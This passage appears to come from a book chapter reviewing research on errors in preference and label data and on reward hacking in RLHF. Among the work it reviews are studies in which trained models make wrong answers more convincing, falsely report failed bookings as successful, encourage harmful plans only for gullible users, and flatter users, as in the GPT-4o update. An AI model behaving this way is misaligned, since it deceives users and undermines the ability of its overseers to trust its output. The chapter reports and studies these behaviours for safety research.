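Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their order on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, the large network NASNet dropped from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes.

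Correctable pictures made up 2.9% of the test set. If they made up 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50, which implies that its lead on them is about ten times its deficit on the rest ($0.91/0.09 \approx 10$). The method may exaggerate this reversal because it favored models that resemble ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 flagged the pictures, and a picture counted as correctable only when people accepted that model's suggestion.

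### Audits of preference data

Wrong preferences are harder to count than wrong photograph labels, because the better of two answers can be a matter of taste. Several audits examine HH-RLHF, the public collection of comparisons that Bai and colleagues gathered to train a helpful and harmless assistant.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched it for choices that contradict those on similar conversations. For each of 160,800 pairs, they found the 15 most similar conversations. They measured how likely a language model thought the recorded choice was, first on its own and then after seeing one neighbour with its recorded choice:

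$$\Delta = \log P(\text{choice} \mid \text{pair, neighbour}) - \log P(\text{choice} \mid \text{pair})$$

If the neighbours make a choice much less likely, the rater probably followed a different standard from the others. A large increase is also suspicious, because it tends to occur when the model initially gave the choice a very low probability. The researchers flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs and had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. In some pairs, the rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

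Song and colleagues audited the dataset's test pairs using Gemini and two other language models, and no person checked the verdicts. All three models gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but the other two models both confirmed only 38 of them.

Other checks of the same dataset give very different figures. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of 2,000 samples. *RLTHF* (2025) counts the choices that a reward model disagrees with after training on them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online make the choices afresh.

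| Source | Judge | Recorded choices disputed |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.9% |
| Song and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, on random pairs | 14.9% |
| *RLTHF* | A reward model trained on the same choices | 25% |
| Wu | 50 people | 43.9% |

None of these figures is a reliable error rate. GPT-4 Turbo saw which answer the rater had chosen and judged whether that choice was reasonable, while Wu's participants chose without knowing the rater's choice. When two answers are almost equally good, either choice is reasonable, but a second person will disagree with the first about half the time. Other datasets show similar disagreement. In four that *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs, though people had not made all of those choices.

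Repairing the data has helped a little. Song and colleagues flipped or deleted the errors that Gemini had confirmed and retrained a language model with DPO. Its accuracy at predicting raters' choices rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, in a single run of each version. The gain may be small partly because training already overrides isolated errors. The model trained on uncorrected data favoured the recorded choice in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors.

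*RLTHF* reports a larger effect from reversing every choice that conflicted with the reward model's predictions. The trained model's win rate against its starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. But a reward model's predictions tend to conflict with choices that differ from the majority's, so reversing those choices also erases the views of raters who sincerely disagreed with the majority.

### Errors in tests of reward models

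Researchers compare reward models on test sets of similar pairs, which have errors of their own. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined seven test sets using the answers of 114 models. They borrowed a formula from exam design for the probability that a model agrees with a label:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ controls how sharply agreement changes with ability. The probability is close to $c$ for very weak models and approaches $d$ for very strong ones. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the formula once with $d = 1$, so that strong models end up agreeing with the label, and once with $d = 0$, so that they end up rejecting it. If the second version fits better, the label is suspect. Excluding items with no single best answer, GPT-5.4 judged 95%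 of the 200 most suspect labels to be wrong.

Many of these errors came from the rules for building the tests. One test pairs a terse "correct" answer with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw, but the terseness is sometimes the worse fault. Builders also copied errors from older datasets. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78% of the bad labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on overlapping data or tuned it to the tests.

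Human checking gave a different result in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), where doctoral students specialising in language processing judged 50 items from RewardBench, one of these test sets. The items were among those that ten strong models most often got wrong, yet the majority vote of three students matched the label 98% of the time. Frequent model errors on an item are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that its label is wrong. Land and Bikel used a more specific sign, looking for items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, but they too relied on a language model to judge them.

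### Raters' beliefs and toxicity labels

Some disagreements come from what raters believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. People who scored higher on a scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities found the anti-Black posts less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings.

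Politics also mattered, with a correlation of −0.44 for conservatives compared with liberals. Race made less difference. On average, Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters scored them 3.59. A company that balanced its raters only by race could therefore miss a larger source of disagreement.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. Ratings were linked to raters' beliefs about racism and hate speech in the same direction as in the first study, but fewer of the other links were statistically significant. Conservative raters and those who scored high on the racism scale were also more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Sap and colleagues cite studies from 2019, one by Sap's own group, in which toxicity detectors wrongly flagged this dialect.

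They also tested Perspective, a popular toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people high on the racism scale more closely than they matched other people's ratings. This match doesn't establish who labelled Perspective's training data.

### How averaging settles a disagreement

Suppose 30% of people in one group and 80% of people in another call a post racist. If the first group supplies 85% of the raters, 37.5% of all raters call the post racist, and the majority label is "not racist". With equal numbers from each group, the figure is 55% and the label changes to "racist", even though opinions within each group are the same. A model trained on the majority label gets no information about whether any raters disagreed.

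Keeping every individual choice preserves disagreement among raters in the reward model, but strong optimisation can still remove it from the answers, as in the earlier Pell Grant example. If 60% of raters prefer a secular reply to a grieving user, nearly all grieving users may receive one, including those who have said they are religious.

### Values missing from the drafts

Raters can choose only among the answers they see. In the Meta study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to span a range of values, for example from religious tradition to secular reason, or from physical and economic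 security to individual autonomy.

Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all favoured secular reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people favoured both values at least as strongly as the models that favoured them least. This figure concerns two broad values and doesn't mean the other 59% disliked the models' answers. It also depends on GPT-4o's classification of the answers, which was 80–91% accurate on examples the researchers had labelled.

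Researchers usually collect preferences by drawing several answers from a model independently. On average, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30%. Standard training methods couldn't learn preferences for either kind of answer from such sets. They also failed on PRISM, a 2024 dataset with demographically balanced raters and answers from 21 models, so recruiting a wider range of people isn't enough.

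Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the two shares to 60% and 53%, and models trained with each of the methods then learned the missing values better. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same set.

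### When raters disagree with themselves

These surveys assume that each person has a fairly settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. One rater in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello", an ordinary greeting and an offer of help, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

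The researchers also compared three pairs of requests from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests were. The two requests in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the other.

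More consistent raters also judged requests more harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters aren't necessarily right, and the measure may favour severe ones, because someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which suggests companies couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

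### Swapped choices

Wu used a method from psychology experiments on choice blindness to test how well people know their own preferences. In the original experiments, people picked one of two faces, the experimenter secretly swapped it for the other, and most of them then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

Each of Wu's 50 participants compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one answer, presented as the one they had picked, and asked for their reasons. On four of those pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four.

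The headline figure does not show how much people's reasons varied. In 42 cases, people defended the swapped answer. One person, for example, praised its clear list of steps, although the answer they had chosen contained no list. In 69 cases the reasons still fitted the original choice, and in 71 they were too vague to classify. Language models did most of this sorting, followed by a manual check.

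This is a small study by a single author. Its 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four. Failing to notice a swap would not make a label wrong, because a company would already have recorded the person's original choice. Participants also had to compare the displayed answer with their memory, because the page no longer showed the other one. The result still suggests that many people hold such preferences only weakly. Wu did not show participants the same pairs again, so the study does not measure how often they would choose differently.

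### Why accuracy can hide wrong labels

Wu then tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. But the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a model about 23 times as large, with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%.

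The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the difference. If people prefer the better answer with probability $P$ and a share $s$ of labels are swapped at random, the better answer wins in the data with probability

$$P' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2s)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as the share of swapped labels, $s$, is below one half, the better answer still wins more often, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. But swapped labels shrink the gap in reward between the two answers. If the better answer wins with probability $P$ = 95% when no labels are swapped, the gap is 2.9. With 16% of labels swapped, the probability $P'$ is 81% and the gap falls to 1.4, about half.

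A smaller gap does less direct damage than a change in ranking. Halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$, so engineers could compensate with stronger optimisation, and best-of-N depends only on the ranking. However, random errors shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, which blurs the difference between strong and weak preferences. Swapping 30% of labels also changed rankings, with the small reward model reversing its preference on about 20% of test pairs.

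Wu also used the damaged models to choose the best of up to 64 answers, and the undamaged model to judge the choices. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information about which answer people preferred. The damaged model's own scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of answers, because the highest score in a set tends to rise as the set grows. An engineer who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were steadily improving.

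Errors that cluster on particular pairs could be worse than random ones. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This result is surprising, since one would expect a model to learn most from clear-cut pairs, and it should be replicated. It would matter if it holds because people are probably least reliable on close calls.

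### What else influences a choice

Raters can also be consistent and wrong. Land and Bikel cite work by Hosking and colleagues, among others, which found that both people and language models give too little weight to factual accuracy and too much to surface features when they label preferences. Song and colleagues found possible examples in HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers graded for helpfulness, where some top-graded answers contained invented citations or wrong dates. They suspect that fluent, well-formatted text impressed the raters.

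The way a company presents the task also matters. Wu cites a 2025 paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which simple changes to the wording or display shifted people's choices. The aim, as the title indicates, was to get people to choose the way the training method assumes they do. This could make it easier to infer a reward from their choices, but a choice that fits that assumption can still favour a bad answer.

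Some raters may ask a chatbot to choose for them. A company that records only the choice can't tell when this happens and would treat the AI feedback as human. If many raters consulted the same chatbot, they would make the same mistakes, and voting would not remove them. Wu disabled copying and pasting during the experiment, which makes consulting a chatbot harder, but a determined participant can still retype the text.

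A chatbot may also repeat a rater's own opinion. Wu had language models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may switch less often, but a rater who mentions which draft she likes can't treat the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

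### What better data collection can fix

Adding raters works well for careless slips. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, five workers who spent about five seconds on each picture rejected 42% of a set of flagged ImageNet labels, while experts who spent over a minute on each rejected 41%. The workers were worse than the experts at finding the right label, and too often accepted the model's suggestion when neither label offered was correct.

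Extra raters are probably most valuable for test sets. Land and Bikel point out that noise can average out over many training examples, while every label in a test set counts as the truth. Consistent with this, 10% random errors reduced accuracy only slightly in Wu's experiment. With a fixed budget, a company might do better to collect one judgement on each of many training pairs and several judgements on each test pair.

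If engineers record which rater made each choice, they can model disagreement instead of averaging it away, but this helps only if the choices express stable views. A personal reward model is of little use for someone who scores the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of questions to find such cases. Repetition won't expose a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean comforting while her colleagues take it to mean informative. A company has to ask raters how they understand the question to find that kind of difference, and then rewrite the question.

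Experts are expensive and don't always agree either. The ImageNet experts initially disagreed on 23% of the pictures and had to settle on the labels together. Their task was factual, as is judging whether a double dose of a drug is safe. A pharmacist's training gives her authority on the dose, but not on whether a grieving patient should receive a religious or a secular reply.

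## Experiments on whether training for approval misleads people

A rater can only reward what seems good to her. If she sometimes mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, training on her approval may teach a policy to give answers that only look right.

### Quality, judgement and reward

Suppose the home-care assistant tells a patient that a certain painkiller is safe to take with his blood-pressure tablets. Whether this is true determines the answer's intended quality, $q$. A rater with a few minutes to decide gives her judgement, $h$. The reward model gives the answer a score, $r$.

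In the experiments on overoptimisation, training kept raising $r$ while raters liked the answers less, so $h$ fell and people could see that something was wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the more dangerous possibility that $r$ and $h$ both rise while $q$ stays the same or falls. Raters would then approve bad answers, and developers who checked a few examples might approve them too.

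To detect this, researchers need tasks with known answers. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that people approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f, \qquad \text{error rate} = c\,(1-t) + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct, and people approve 70% of the correct ones ($t$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($f$). They then approve 55% of all answers and misjudge 35%. If training raises $f$ to 60% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 65% although the answers are no better, and the error rate rises to 45%. If people had instead become more generous towards all answers, so that $t$ also rose by 20 points, the error rate would have stayed at 35%.

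### Agreeing with the user

A simple way for a model to win approval is to agree with the person who gives it. Sharma and colleagues studied this behaviour, called sycophancy, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Williams, Carroll and colleagues write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that this paper and an earlier one by Perez and colleagues showed that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that RLHF contributes. One likely reason is that people give higher ratings to answers that support their biases. But it remained unclear how much of the sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much the models had already learned from their original training text. Both could matter, since in theory preference training amplifies behaviour the starting model already shows.

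Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model could mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the model had been told to deceive. The tests therefore don't show that ordinary training produces misleading answers.

More recent measurements suggest that sycophancy hasn't gone away, but they are hard to combine. In 2026 tests, Shapira and colleagues and Wu found that reward models sometimes favour agreement over accuracy, and that most language models readily give up a choice when challenged. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's answers shift when the user states a different preference. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 68.5% on this measure before further training and 70.0% after ordinary preference training, a negligible difference. None of these results shows how often the chatbots released in 2026 flatter people in everyday conversations.

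### Evaluators before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a language model with 7 billion parameters received a question about a long passage and two possible answers. It had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it against two reward models. One had learned from about 8,500 human verdicts on such arguments, and the other from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

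In the second task, a similar-sized model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official tests for its problem (34 on average). There weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers first observed how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The training therefore used a weak verifiable reward in place of human raters.

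The researchers then recruited people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, using answers the model gave before and after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers had already dropped recruits who did poorly, cheated or were careless in a practice round, so ordinary raters might do worse.

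Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
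| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their approval of wrong answers rose by much more than their overall approval, so they probably also became less likely to approve correct ones.

The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The programming result was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$), which is unsurprising with ten people. Evaluators also didn't try less hard when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the trained and untrained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

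The evaluators' comments help explain why they failed. Before training, the reading model's false arguments often contradicted themselves, for example by starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the programs tended to pass. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

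Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. On 160 of the questions, correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose far less than it had under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the earlier rise.

A probe for detecting deception, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment. Other researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3% of the time. Success at catching planted deception may therefore not predict how well a probe catches deception that arises by accident.

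### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found two serious problems in its code. First, both reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story the question was about. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible, with no way to check it against the story.

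The second problem is that the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story, although the stories average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question. It judged 88.6% of them insufficient in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set. GPT-4o's judgments could be wrong, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

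On most questions, then, the policy could only guess. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Because $c$ stayed near one half, the policy could gain reward only by making its guesses sound better.

The team then repeated the training but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. A training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70% instead. A policy that can find the right answer evidently learns to do so, even when its reward model was trained on general preferences.

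The original model couldn't read such long texts, so they had also switched to a newer one, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and rewritten the reward model's instructions to tell it to distrust quotations that don't appear in the story. To separate these effects, they kept the other changes but removed the full story. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. But even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This contradicts the claim in their summary that the missing text alone caused the fall. The newer model or the new instructions must have helped prevent it.

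A model's answers can mislead people even if its accuracy has not fallen. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model that kept guessing but gave better arguments for its guesses would fit that finding, but it would not meet Chandna and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall.

The re-examination has other limits. It repaired only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. It also included no new human evaluators. The repaired model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

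The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

### The reply, and what remains of the result

The original researchers replied in the forum version of the re-examination that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, meant to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception directly. They also say that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same.

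The argument about the reward model has some merit, because raters often judge answers without reading the source, and a reward model trained on their choices will reflect that. But the judges in the earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite had help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text. The argument doesn't apply to the shortened stories given to the policy, since these don't imitate any weakness in a rater. The original paper also described its training as standard. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without a story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so readers could hardly have noticed the difference.

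The reading experiments show that training against a reward that can't detect the truth can make wrong answers more convincing to real people, including people whose judgements played no part in the training. They don't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not challenge the measurements of evaluators' errors. The programming result seems more reliable, although it is based on ten evaluators and a hand-written reward.

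Missing information is also a realistic problem. The home-care assistant never receives patients' kidney results. If its reward model doesn't receive them either, training can't teach the assistant which patients need a lower dose, but it can still make the assistant sound sure.

### When approval comes from users

Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements, but they accept that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 also drew on users' ratings.

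User feedback is attractive to companies because it is free, arrives continuously and reflects what customers like. Williams and colleagues studied how training on it might change a model, using language models to play the users. In each round, the assistant held conversations, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained the assistant on the clearest successes and failures. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all these situations. Within a few rounds, it learned the behaviours in the table.

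| Situation | What earned approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | No mention of the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about a risky choice | The user takes the risk and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
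| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then changed the first situation so that only 2% of users still rewarded encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to encourage harmful plans with the 2% and behaved well with everyone else. Before each conversation, it read a short description of the user, which portrayed susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The results were similar when the descriptions didn't say this outright, so the assistant could use other cues.

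A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement raises approval by $g$ among a share $s$ of users and lowers it by $l$ among the rest. If the assistant treats everyone alike, encouragement pays only when

$$s\,g > (1-s)\,l$$

With $s = 0.02$, the gain $g$ has to be more than 49 times the loss $l$. If the assistant can tell the groups apart, it can encourage only the first, which raises total approval however small $s$ is. There is probably a lower limit on $s$ in practice, because a very rare group provides few training examples, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign of one at 2%.

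A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in the conversations they rate, which can let a policy exploit weaknesses specific to each user. Some paid raters also reveal themselves this way, since the workers in Bai and colleagues' project talked to the assistant before choosing between its answers.

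### Attempts to prevent the manipulation

Williams and colleagues tried adding examples from safety datasets to each round of training. The examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it made the booking assistant's harmful behaviour harder to spot. The filter removed the obvious dishonesty, while training still rewarded the assistant for winning users' approval. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

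Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when every user had rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, the scores matched the starting model's. A test that averages over ordinary prompts tends to miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

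### How far to trust simulated users

The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues call the risky-choice scenario unrealistic because the harmful option always turned out pleasantly. Real users also vary more, change their minds, and often don't rate anything.

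One reason to take the results seriously is that they depend on only a few people being susceptible. It seems plausible that at least 2% of users would sometimes reward flattery or encouragement that harms them. It is less certain that a model could identify those users as easily in real conversations, where nobody supplies a character description. Some of the simulated weaknesses are also nearly universal. For example, anyone may give a thumbs up to a failed booking if they can't see that it failed.

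A proper test of this would expose real people to a model that might learn to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues cite a human study by Wen and colleagues as support, but Chandna and colleagues later found problems with that study that weaken its support for the reading task.

### Asking for the rating later

A user who rates a booking straight away doesn't yet know that it failed and will only find out at the airport. Liang and colleagues propose collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences of the advice. A company can't wait for every outcome or let people come to harm, so the researchers' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), uses a language model to simulate what happens next. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations.

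In the main RLHS example, a shopper needs a television with a certain resolution, and only the assistant can see the specifications. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learns to claim that a set has the feature when it doesn't, because the shopper leaves satisfied. Under RLHS, the evaluator finds out that the purchase was a mistake before rating the assistant. The assistant's claims can still affect what the shopper buys, but they can't change whether the television has the feature, so a false claim no longer earns a good rating.

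Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a limited view of the future can miss. Suppose each step of the outcome is worth between 0 and 1, and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps ahead, the part she misses can change the total by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, an outcome can be worth at most 10 in total. An evaluator who sees nothing beyond the conversation ($N = 0$) could miss up to 9, one who sees 20 steps past it up to about 1.1, and one who sees 40 steps up to about 0.13. These limits assume that what the evaluator sees is accurate.

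The researchers tested the trained assistants with 200 people recruited online. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. "True benefit" in the table is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a product that meets the requirement, it is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid.

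| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have judged the two assistants equally good, even though the average shopper who used the first assistant would have been better off buying nothing.

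The people in this study judged only the finished assistants. A language model played the shoppers and made the choices used to train both assistants, so the "immediate feedback" assistant learned from AI feedback, not human feedback. The participants also chose from set questions and received replies written in advance. The study is good evidence that the two ways of training produce different advice, but weaker evidence about how much real shoppers' ratings would mislead an assistant.

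The simulator doesn't have to be very good. When the assistant's own small model served as the simulator, the average benefit in a separate simulated test was still positive, at 0.12, compared with 0.18 for a much larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. But shopping is easy to simulate, because the simulator can look up whether a television has the right resolution, and the consequences of medical advice are much harder. If the simulator makes the same mistake as the home-care assistant and treats a double dose as making up for a missed one, it will show the evaluator a healthy patient, and she will reward the wrong advice with more confidence than before.

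## Records from deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, much as researchers had done earlier with simulated users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to the earlier account,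 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to memory and the use of feedback, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It doesn't explain what the primary signal was or how much weight each signal had.

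Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how they could still do harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 after one change and by 0.2 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to favour it. Engineers who tested each change alone would always find the honest answer ahead. Removing any one change would prevent the reversal, so none is the sole cause.

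In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. About three days later, it called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and named the new reward as one example among the changes. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Separating the causes would require retraining the model with each change left out and comparing the results, and neither account includes such a comparison. Thumbs-up ratings are still a likely contributor, because users tend to reward agreement and training amplifies whatever earns reward.

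Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further, claiming that OpenAI gave more weight to user satisfaction and put immediate gratification ahead of avoiding potential harm. OpenAI's admission about short-term feedback gives this claim some support, but outsiders can't tell how large the shift was without knowing how OpenAI weighted the feedback.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

The model generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The small group seemed to like the new version.

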